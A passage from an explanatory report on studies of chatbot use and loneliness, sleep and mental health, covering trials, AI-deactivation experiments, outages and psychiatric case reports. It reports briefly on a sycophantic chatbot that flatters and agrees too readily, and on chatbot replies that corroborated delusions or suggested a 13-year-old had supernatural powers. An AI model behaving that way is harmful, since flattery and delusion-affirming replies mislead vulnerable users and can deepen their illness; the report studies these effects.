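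Van Swearingen and colleagues also compared users with one another and found that people who opened the app on more days had slightly better scores at week four than others who had started at the same level. For sleep, each additional day of use was associated with a score 0.028 points better, and the number of days explained about 1% of the remaining variation. The number of messages did not predict sleep or any other measure of daily functioning. The researchers suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may help more than encouraging long conversations. But people whose month is going well may find it easier to keep up a habit such as using the app. The advice also serves the commercial interest of a company that wants users to return.

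### Regression to the mean

People often look for help when they feel unusually bad. Suppose Nora's rating of her sleep varies between 3 and 7 from week to week and averages 5. She is most likely to download a mental health app in a week when she rates it 3. A month later, her rating will probably be closer to 5, even if the app had no effect. This is called *regression to the mean*, and it occurs whenever researchers select people partly because of an extreme score and the scores vary over time.

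A simple formula shows how large the effect can be:

expected later score = usual average + r × (first score − usual average)

Here r is the correlation between the first and later scores, about 0.52 for sleep in the Ash study. Suppose people like Ash's users normally rate their sleep at 5.7 on average, and they signed up when it had dropped to 4.38. Their expected score four weeks later is 5.7 + 0.52 × (4.38 − 5.7), or about 5.01, close to the 5.02 the study found.

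Nobody knows these users' usual average, so this doesn't show that Ash had no effect. But regression to the mean could explain the entire improvement even if they had always slept badly, since an average of 5.7 would still count as poor sleep by a cutoff the researchers cite. The researchers list regression to the mean as a possible explanation, along with natural recovery.

Regression to the mean can also make a product look harmful, and this may have happened in the Reddit study. The researchers matched the other groups to Replika users by giving more weight to people who had written similarly lonely posts. If those posts were unusual for members of a film forum, the people who wrote them would probably become less lonely over the following year. Replika users' loneliness would fall less if they were lonelier in general.

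The study's figures fit this explanation. Its reported mean differences appear to be proportional changes from the year before. If so, lonely language rose by only about 3% among Replika users but fell by 30% to 47% in the other groups, and most of the estimated effect on loneliness would come from improvement among people who didn't use Replika. Suicidal language rose by about 12% among Replika users, so regression to the mean is less likely to explain all of that result.

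### Who is left at the end

The Ash study counted only people who answered both times. This avoids comparing everyone at the start with a smaller group at the end, but the people who remained may still be the ones who improved.

Suppose 100 people try an app. Half improve by one point and half get worse by one point, so the average change is zero. If 40 of those who improved answer the second questionnaire, but only 20 of those who got worse do, the average change among the 60 who answer is a gain of a third of a point. The app would appear to work only because more of the users who got worse had deleted it and didn't answer.

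The error can also go the other way, since people who feel better may stop using a mental health app because they no longer need it. Van Swearingen and colleagues mention both possibilities and can't tell which was more common. Their participants were unusually committed, using Ash on nearly 18 of the first 28 days on average, and using it more than a random sample of its users did.

Randomly assigning some people to wait a month before getting the app would control for seasonal changes and for regression to the mean, since both groups would have signed up at a low point. It would not remove bias from dropout if people left the two groups for different reasons.

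The results for Ash and Character.AI can't be used to rank the two products, because differences between the studies might account for the different results. Ash users signed up for help with their mental health, while the Character.AI survey mostly reached people who had already used the platform for months. The Ash study measured change over four weeks, while much of the Character.AI evidence comes from comparing different people at one point in time.

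### Phone use and sleep on a watch

The sleep result for Ash depends on people's own ratings. Research on phones has combined objective records of use with sleep data from wearables. For *Sleep and smartphone use* (2026), Decorte, Poels and colleagues collected 14 days of data from 68 adults in Belgium who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch. The watch recorded sleep and showed roughly when people were in bed. Screenshots from the phone showed how long they used it each hour.

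| Comparison | Phone use in bed and sleep that night | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same person | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Between people | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.09 |

People who used their phones more in bed did not sleep more or less than others. But when people used their phones in bed more than they usually did, they slept slightly longer. If these figures are based on the overall spread of the data, 44 more minutes of phone use in bed went with about seven more minutes of sleep. Total daily phone use had no clear link with sleep in either comparison.

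The link between one night's sleep and the next depended on whether people were compared with themselves or with others. People who slept longer than they usually did tended to sleep less the next night, perhaps because they were less tired. But people who slept longer than others one night tended to do so again the next. A survey that asked people once how long they had slept could find only the second pattern.

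The extra seven minutes don't show that phones help people sleep. Someone who goes to bed at ten instead of midnight has more time both to use a phone and to sleep. The watch may also have counted time awake as sleep. In Apple's validation, it correctly identified about 98% of sleep but only 75% of time awake. If it recorded a quarter of those 44 minutes on the phone as sleep, it would add 11 minutes, more than the extra seven. Decorte and colleagues note that even a real increase might mean that people needed more sleep because they had rested badly.

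The sample was also small, and 94% of participants had been through higher education. Two weeks is too short to detect a gradual shift in bedtime like the one imagined for Dev.

None of the chatbot studies described here combines an AI usage log with sleep data from a wearable, and such a study may not exist yet. The Ash study comes closest, but its sleep data are self-reported. The method isn't new. *Leave your smartphone out of bed* describes a four-month study that combined records of typing and app use with data from a sleep-tracking ring. The screenshots in the Belgian study also listed each person's three most-used apps for the day, so if a chatbot had been among them, the researchers would have known which one it was and how many minutes it was used.

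## Experiments that assign or remove AI use

The people in these surveys and follow-up studies chose how much to use a chatbot, and whatever influenced that choice could also have influenced how they were doing. In experiments, researchers have instead randomly assigned people to start using a chatbot, to use one version rather than another, or to stop using AI altogether.

### What random assignment settles

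If a coin toss decides who gets a chatbot, insomnia can't be the reason someone has one. Any difference in sleep between the two groups at the end is then due to either the chatbot or chance, provided that neither measurement errors nor dropout favor one group.

The protection covers only comparisons between the groups as the researchers assigned them. If a trial gives a hundred people a chatbot and those who use it most end up the loneliest, that finding is no stronger than one from a survey, because nobody assigned those people to use it most. Excluding people who ignored their instructions causes the same problem, since someone who can't go two weeks without a chatbot probably differs from someone who can. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone by assigned group, whether or not they did as asked. This *intention-to-treat* analysis tends to understate the effect of following the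 instructions.

Experiments that give people AI and experiments that take it away also measure different effects. Suppose Ben used to call his brother for help with his taxes but has asked a chatbot instead for the past two years. Getting the chatbot may have ended the calls within a month, but losing it for two weeks may not bring them back, especially if his brother has also got out of the habit. Losing it could also cause problems unrelated to its effects while he had it, such as falling behind at work.

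Trials that introduce people to AI are becoming harder to run because fewer people are new to it. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), the researcher Dora Zhao explains that AI assistants were already common when her team planned its study. The team wanted to study the effects of sustained use, whereas many existing experiments had looked at people who were just starting.

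### Nine versions of a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial that ran alongside OpenAI's analysis of voice conversations. All 981 participants were given a chatbot. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

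In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

The original March 2025 version put more emphasis on differences between conditions. MIT Media Lab's summary from that time linked personal conversations to more loneliness but, with moderate use, to less dependence and problematic use. It also reported that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users.

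Results for "moderate" or "heavy" users are hard to interpret even when participants are randomly assigned to conditions, because they still choose how much to use the product. For example, suppose an engaging voice makes lonely people chat for longer but makes nobody lonelier. Heavy users of the voice version would be lonelier than heavy users of the text version, and the voice would look harmful. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this mistake.

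Voluntary use of the chatbot was linked to worse outcomes. But according to MIT Media Lab's summary, the trial can't establish that either the time people spent using it or personal traits, such as a tendency to become attached, caused those outcomes.

The trial also doesn't show that chatbots have no effect, because everyone in it used one, a limitation that De Freitas (2026) points out in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. If all nine versions increased loneliness by the same amount, the conditions would not differ. The trial could also have missed small differences between versions. With about 327 people assigned to each of text, neutral voice and engaging voice, a single measurement would reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more, though adjusting for people's starting scores would make smaller differences detectable.

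### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with an AI companion or playing word games. Chatting with the companion had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But with about 90 people per group and one measurement, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, so it would probably have missed effects as small as those found in larger trials. People who saw the companion as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but this difference may have other causes because people weren't randomly assigned to see it that way.

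In another trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

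The comparison with journaling is useful because both groups had a daily task and a reason to reflect. The comparison with another student is harder to interpret because, as De Freitas notes, the students in that group first met briefly in person, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. In his own team's experiments, people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. This relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up from one session to the next.

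In the largest trial, conducted in France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The people assigned to chat became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, reported more depressed feelings and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365 and reports that the chatbot group also spent less time in person with friends and family. Participants in that group still rated the conversations as enjoyable, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have concluded that they were going well.

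*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the plan for the trial, gives reasons to expect either benefit or harm. Talking through a problem with an AI might help people cope and repair their relationships, or it might encourage them to dwell on it. An AI that took the user's side in a quarrel could make a grievance worse. Fréget told Osmonbekov that this sort of conversation might leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend.

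But the control group had no daily task, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of spending time on one's troubles every day. Keeping a diary might have had the same effect. Participants chose their own AI tools, and the researchers didn't see the conversations, so the trial can't identify which model or kind of reply was responsible. Participants also self-reported how often they had chatted.

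The harm may also be small. The plan was for about 4,000 people per group to complete the trial, enough to detect effects of about 0.06 SD. An effect can be statistically significant in a trial of that size and still be too small for most people to notice.

Other instructions and products can give the opposite result. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which college students who received a well-being app did better emotionally than those who didn't. Both the app and the French instructions involved chatting with AI, but the app was built around well-being exercises, while the instructions were to talk about personal matters with any AI tool. An average effect of "AI use" across the two would be hard to apply to either.

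### Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

Trials in which everyone gets a chatbot and only one feature differs are more useful to developers, because they compare designs directly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalization this way. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. One version had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

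Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, but personalization made no significant difference to this. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile ended up 0.29 SD more comfortable asking experts for advice than those with the basic version. The difference for asking friends was similar (0.25 SD) but not quite significant.

Akbulut and colleagues interpret this as the profile preventing a decline, since people with the other two versions became less comfortable seeking advice from humans over the five days. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a profile may seem more like a machine and therefore less like a substitute for a friend. Because participants were randomly assigned, the trial supports a difference between the versions. It can't show that the other two chatbots caused a decline, because no group went without a chatbot. The trial also measured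 how comfortable people felt asking for advice, not whether they asked for it.

Akbulut and colleagues describe two related trials. In one, Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. This had some effect on users' attachment to the chatbot, but letting it remember earlier chats made no difference to their social or emotional health. In the other, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that people became less satisfied with human interaction after repeated exposure to a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters and agrees too readily. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that both trials found little evidence of changes in broader psychological well-being.

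### Two weeks without AI assistants

That paper reports the deactivation experiment mentioned at the start of this report. Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 people to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to avoid them for one day. Several of the researchers also worked on the Character.AI surveys.

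Most participants did not use ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations.

Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked the list of recent conversations in their ChatGPT accounts to detect ChatGPT use on a phone. The researchers relied on participants to report any use of other companies' AI apps on their phones, which the extension couldn't detect. Of those who completed the final survey of the two-week period, 81% of the long-break group and 92% of the one-day group had followed their instructions fully.

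Everyone filled in a survey before the break and four more during the two weeks. On 11 other days, they answered short questions about their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socializing and working. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group. The ranges are approximate, calculated from the reported p-values.

| Outcome | Difference in SD units | 95% confidence interval |
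|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| In-person interaction | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Number of interactions, daily surveys | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Time socializing, daily surveys | 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Time working, daily surveys | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |

A 0.10 SD drop in loneliness would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 to about 46th, counting from the least lonely. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. The difference in time spent socializing was not significant on average, but it grew significantly over the two weeks, as did the difference in the number of interactions.

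In the two-week group, 41.5% said their social lives had improved, 42.3% reported little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed experiences. In 7.7% of answers, people said they had asked other people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. Others mentioned having more free time or being more present in conversations.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace small exchanges with other people, even when people don't use them for company. Their mediation analysis of time spent socializing and satisfaction with it is consistent with this. But it shares a weakness with the mediation analysis in the Character.AI study, because the researchers randomized access to AI but not how much people socialized.

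### Two weeks after the break

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had taken the long break were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 SD. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, although neither difference had been significant at the end of the break.

The two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use between the groups was not significant. The two-week group spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over the fortnight than before the experiment, or about five fewer minutes a day.

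A lasting drop in loneliness could mean that people had got back into the habit of asking others for help. It could also mean that completing the break gave them a sense of achievement that influenced their answers, which would fit with feeling more competent. The follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How far to trust the result

Participants inevitably knew which group they were in. A person who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to have seen more of their friends and so report that they did. The one-day break was partly meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess. The lack of improvement in reported mood is mildly reassuring, since people trying to please the researchers might also have reported feeling better. But participants could probably guess that less AI use was expected to increase social contact more easily than they could guess a hypothesis about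 mood.

People earned an $80 bonus for completing the two-week break and $5.71 for the one-day break. Perhaps partly because of this difference, 86% of the two-week group answered the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If lonely people were more likely than others to drop out of one group, this could distort the result.

A rough calculation suggests that dropout is unlikely to explain the whole 0.10 SD difference. If everyone who stayed in the one-day group would also have stayed in the two-week group, the extra people who stayed in the two-week group would be about 13.5% of those who finished it. To produce the whole difference on their own, they would need to have improved by about 0.74 SD more than everyone else (0.10 ÷ 0.135). Dropout could more easily explain part of the difference.

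Participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would have refused. Those people may depend on AI the most. OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a research grant but had no role in designing the study or deciding to publish it.

Finally, the researchers had registered a plan to compare the survey before the break with the one at the end, but their main analysis used all five surveys. Zhao and colleagues report that the planned comparison gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction. Those estimates could still be less certain, which matters for the loneliness result because its p-value of 0.028 was not far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

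### Effects that don't track usage

The break reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. The reduction was about 0.11 SD larger for each standard deviation of account age, so it was about 0.21 SD for people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average and close to zero for people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer. The effect barely changed with how much time people usually spent on AI each day, by an estimated 0.002 SD for each standard deviation of daily time.

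This makes sense if the harm comes from the conversations with people that AI replaces. Suppose Nora used to call her sister every Sunday to plan the week's meals and now asks a chatbot. She loses the call whether the chatbot takes two minutes or forty. If Ana, who barely uses AI, and Dev, who uses it for hours, each lose a similar call, their loneliness may increase by the same amount. A company that compared minutes of use with loneliness would then find no relationship and might conclude that its product was harmless.

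Comparing Nora's weeks of heavy and light use wouldn't help either, because the Sunday call doesn't resume in a week when she uses the chatbot less. Similarly, in the follow-up survey, loneliness clearly differed between the groups even though recorded use no longer did.

The trial by Fang and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes, but the trial did not show that the chatbot caused them. An outward signal can therefore correlate with usage without being caused by it, and a chatbot can affect a signal that does not correlate with usage. Researchers often treat a link that strengthens with the dose as a sign of causation, but minutes of use may be a poor measure of the dose with chatbots.

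The estimate of 0.002 for daily time is less conclusive than it looks. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect on someone with much heavier use than average could be nearly twice the average effect, or almost nothing. The researchers relied on people's own estimates of their daily use and excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, both of which make a link harder to find. Account age wasn't randomly assigned. People who signed up in ChatGPT's first months may differ from later users in their jobs or number of friends, and those differences could explain why the break affected them more.

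### How many people a trial needs

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of at least 0.30 SD and found one of 0.10. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of reaching that threshold if the effect is real. Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD requires about 174 people per group. Detecting one a third that size, 0.10 SD, requires 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 per group, which is nine times as many.

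This assumes that researchers measure each person once, at the end. Most of the variation in loneliness comes from lasting differences between people, and a measurement before the trial lets researchers remove much of it. Several measurements afterward also average out some of the day-to-day noise. If r is the correlation between any two measurements of the same person, one measurement before the trial and k afterward multiply the required number by:

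(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k − r²

With r = 0.8 and four later measurements, this is 3.4 ÷ 4 − 0.64 = 0.21, so the required number falls to about 330 people per group. The table shows the reduction for a stable outcome (possibly loneliness) and for one that fluctuates more (possibly mood).

| Measurements of each person | People per group, r = 0.8 | People per group, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 1,570 | 1,570 |
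| One before, one at the end | 565 | 1,180 |
| One before, four after | 330 | 590 |

These figures assume that the effect is the same at all four later measurements. If it builds up slowly, the early ones contribute little.

The trial had just over 300 people per group, but it could detect an effect of 0.10 SD because it measured them repeatedly. Dropout and missed surveys reduced its precision somewhat. Judging by its p-value, it had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true effect of that size, and an estimate had to be at least about 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, only an overestimate could have been significant. A second trial of the same size might well find nothing significant, and that alone wouldn't show that the first was wrong.

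### Giving up social media

Economists had already run deactivation experiments with social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to give up Facebook for four weeks, which improved participants' subjective well-being by 0.09 SD. In a much larger trial, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues compared people who stopped using one of the platforms for six weeks with people who stopped for one week. Compared with the one-week group, emotional state improved by 0.06 SD among people who gave up Facebook and 0.04 SD among those who gave up Instagram.

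Giving up AI assistants for two weeks affected loneliness about as much as giving up social media for longer affected well-being and mood. The trials measured different outcomes over different periods, so the similar effects don't mean the products are equally harmful. Loneliness may also respond more readily than mood to an extra conversation with a colleague.

Giving up social media improved mood and giving up AI had no significant effect, but the AI trial was too small to show whether their effects on mood differ. In its follow-up survey, emotional state was 0.08 SD better in the two-week group, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.22. The effects of giving up Facebook and Instagram fall well within that range, as does no effect. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD with a single measurement would take about 4,360 people per group.

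### Would sensors have helped?

The deactivation experiment measured AI use partly with software but relied on participants to report their social contact, and what they expected the break to do could have influenced their reports. Sensor data could show whether they saw more people or only remembered doing so. Recording could also start weeks before the break, which would give each person a better baseline than one survey.

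The sensor would have to measure contact accurately. If its readings correlate 0.5 with actual contact, an effect of 0.18 SD on contact will appear as 0.09 SD in the data. With one measurement per person, the required number of people rises from about 485 per group to about 1,940. Averaging the sensor's daily readings reduces random errors but not persistent ones, such as those from a daily commute on a crowded train.

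The break from AI could also make some sensor readings misleading. A phone that infers sleep from inactivity would record more sleep if the extension stopped Nora from chatting while she lay awake, and random assignment would make this false improvement look like a proven effect of giving up AI. The call log would understate social contact if participants asked people their questions in person instead of by phone.

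A wearable would help most with measuring sleep, which neither the deactivation experiment nor the French trial planned to measure. Suppose that giving up AI adds six minutes of sleep a night and that people's average sleep has a standard deviation of one hour. With perfect measurement, a trial would need about 1,570 people per group. If each night's reading had a random error of 128 minutes, as with the phone app in the student study, the error in a two-week average would be 128 ÷ √14, or about 34 minutes. The standard deviation of the recorded averages would then rise from 60 to about 69 minutes, and the trial would need about 2,080 people per group. A large trial could recruit the extra third, but the comparison would be biased if blocking the chatbot changed how the device records time spent lying awake.

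## Service outages and clinical cases

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants made participants less lonely, but they had all agreed to the break. A service outage also cuts off people who would have refused one, and clinical cases describe people who became too ill to take part in a trial. Nobody planned either as research, so both often lack the measurements needed to interpret them.

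### What an outage could show

A *natural experiment* is an event outside researchers' control that changes people's circumstances in a way that resembles random assignment. A chatbot outage can be one because its timing doesn't depend on whether a particular user slept badly, argued with a relative or felt low.

The timing of outages isn't completely random, since servers may be more likely to fail when many people are using them. Researchers would therefore need to compare the night of an outage with the same night in other weeks. They would also need a comparison group, because all users lose the service at once and something else that night, such as a big football match, could affect when they go to bed.

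Suppose a company had permission to link its logs to data from users' watches. On ordinary Tuesdays, people who chat late fall asleep at 12:40 on average, and people who chat only during the day fall asleep at 11:50. On the night of the outage, the late chatters fall asleep 30 minutes earlier, at 12:10, and the others 5 minutes earlier, at 11:45. The outage appears to have made the late chatters fall asleep 25 minutes earlier, by the difference-in-differences method that Yuan and colleagues used on Reddit posts.

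Even this would measure only the effect of unexpectedly losing the chatbot for one evening. Some users would switch to another chatbot, and others might stay up waiting for the service to return. A one-night outage also couldn't show how months of use had affected someone's friendships.

### Posts during Character.AI outages

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study of outages based on several days of activity in a Reddit forum for Character.AI users, which had about 2.5 million members. The forum normally received about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on June 10, the rate rose to roughly 1,000 an hour, and negative posts spiked.

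Many posts made during outages described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. People also described disrupted sleep and neglected responsibilities, and asked other users for support. The institute's report doesn't give the share of posts that described each problem or explain how the researchers classified the posts.

The lack of detail matters especially for sleep, because a count of posts about disrupted sleep would combine opposite effects. One user might write that she can't fall asleep without her usual chat, which is an effect of losing the service, while another writes that he has been chatting until four every morning, which is an effect of using it.

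*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzed teenagers' posts about companion chatbots. One post described a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Another described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. The paper notes that an outage doesn't necessarily distress every user.

### Who posts, and what their distress means

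Even if each of the 1,000 posts in an hour came from a different person, only about one member in 2,500 posted. Members who had gone to bed, or who used the time to call a friend, had little reason to mention it. Suppose 10% of users are upset by an outage and half of them post about it, while only 1% of the others post. About 85% of those posting would be upset, compared with 10% of all users. Some of the surge may also have come from people asking whether the service was down for everyone, as they might if a banking app failed.

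Distress at losing a service doesn't show that using it did harm, since people would also be distressed to lose their glasses or their best friend. For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine various losses and rate how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet.

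Distress doesn't show that the service was harmless either. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, quote a married father who felt empty after deleting a role-play app because he was spending more and more time in its world. He could have felt this way whether the app had been taking him away from his family, giving him comfort he lacked elsewhere, or both. Many teenagers quoted in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) also found it emotionally hard to quit Character.AI. This is a sign of attachment, but it doesn't show how they were doing before they became attached.

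It would be more informative to know how people felt after a longer time without the chatbot, but outages usually end too soon to find out. If they felt bad for three days and then better than before, the chatbot was probably doing some harm. If they still felt worse after two months, it may have been helping them.

### Removing a feature or a companion

Some product changes last longer than outages. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without warning and took more than a month to restore it for existing users. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* compared 12,793 posts in Replika forums from before and after the removal. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%). At the earlier rate, about 13 of the later posts would have mentioned them, so the increase amounts to about 50.

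The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, but in 32 of the 100, users blamed such struggles on changes in their Replika. The share of all posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points. It did not rise at the same time of year in 2022 or after a different Replika update, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is an unlikely explanation. The researchers still caution that this comparison can't establish causation.

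In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 such events, ranging from new restrictions to complete shutdowns, and looked for a pattern across the 19 that had enough data to analyze. They used 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit forums, covering the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after it.

Their method, an *interrupted time series*, estimates the trend before an event, extends it past the event and measures how far the later data depart from it. In simplified form:

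expected level on day t = baseline + earlier trend × t + background changes + jump + change in trend × t

Day 0 is the day of the event, and the last two terms apply only from then on. The researchers estimated the background changes using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. The table shows the average jump in three kinds of language, with intervals converted from the paper's figures.

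| Language suggesting | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |

If 5% of posts had seemed anxious before an event, a 10.1% rise in the odds would bring that to about 5.5%. The increase in stress faded at a rate that would have ended it in about 15 days, just after the study's window closed.

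Loneliness and depression did not clearly jump on average. However, the odds of lonely language rose about 35% more when a change took away something users relied on for the relationship than when it didn't. They also rose about 49% more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. These comparisons are rough because they are based on only 19 events.

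Do and colleagues included an event only if users had lost the companion altogether or had visibly objected to the change. This probably makes the average look worse, because it leaves out changes that users ignored or welcomed.

The study also measured posts instead of following individuals. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts a day, and 50 of them seem anxious. A change then prompts 200 more posts from people who rarely write, and 40 of those seem anxious. The anxious share rises from 5% to 7.5%, even if the regular members write as they did before.

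### Two missed opportunities

Removing one model while leaving the rest of a product in place could help show whether an effect comes from that particular model. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model many users were attached to, from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o after users complained. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire the model on February 13.

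After each removal of GPT-4o, researchers could have compared changes in sleep or social contact between people who mostly used that model and people who used others. The August removal was the cleaner natural experiment because it was sudden, but it was brief. In February, users had two weeks to adjust or find a replacement before the model was removed.

Posts about GPT-4o can't replace such a study. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. The posts show why people wanted to keep the model, but not whether those people slept better or saw more of their friends after it was gone. People who welcomed its removal also had little reason to use the hashtag.

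Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors allows another useful comparison, between users just under 18, who lost access, and users just over 18, who kept it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit under-18s to two hours a day, then lower the limit until the ban took effect by November 25. The two groups are nearly the same age, so if their sleep began to differ when the younger group lost access, the ban would be a strong candidate for the cause. The comparison would be weaker if many minors lied about their age or moved to other chatbots.

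Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users called the ban "absolute hell". That describes how they felt about losing access, but a study of the ban's effects would need data on how they were sleeping and whom they were spending time with a few months later.

### The order of events in three cases

Case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, cover few people but often give far more detail about sleep, relationships and symptoms. Three from 2026 involve psychosis or mania in people who used chatbots heavily: Shah and Morrin's *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* and Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers*.

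| Patient | What came first | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event | About a week of euphoria, severe insomnia, long conversations with ChatGPT and grandiose delusions |
| Man aged 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Social withdrawal, odd behavior and a belief that online media contained coded messages for him | Six weeks of medication with little improvement, then most evenings alone with a chatbot |
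| Girl aged 13 (Aquilina) | Thousands of chatbot messages over three months | A week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behavior, with delusions and hallucinations by the time she reached the hospital |

The 19-year-old had already withdrawn from people when he began spending his evenings with the chatbot. Those evenings can't explain why he first withdrew, though they may have deepened his isolation. His parents also noticed that he was becoming more secretive.

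In the girl's case, the chatbot use came first, and some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had a slight fever and her confusion came and went, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, so her doctors ran extensive physical tests. Her parents found the messages only after they confiscated her phone, so they couldn't have described this order of events from memory alone.

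The man in his 30s had used AI at home and at work for several years before his illness. He was also under stress at work, in debt from gambling and still affected by a parent's death. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause, and say that any contribution from ChatGPT is speculative. Other cases are similarly confounded. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer whose paranoid delusions and insomnia began after several stresses had built up.

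His case also shows why counting social contacts can mislead. A phone that counted the people near him might have recorded an unusually sociable week, because he was impulsively sociable with strangers during the episode. But he wrote afterward that his attachment to the chatbot had pulled him away from human relationships and that he had ignored his family, friends and doctors.

### Why sleep loss is hard to interpret

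The man slept about five hours in total over six nights, an average of 50 minutes a night. A watch would probably have detected a change that large, but not its cause.

Sleep loss can help cause psychosis or mania, particularly in someone who is already vulnerable, but it can also be an early symptom. A person entering a manic episode may need little sleep and feel full of energy at three in the morning, when a chatbot may be the only company available. Long conversations at night can also cause people to lose sleep. Mania can therefore keep someone awake, an absorbing conversation with a chatbot can keep them up longer, and the additional lost sleep can make the mania worse.

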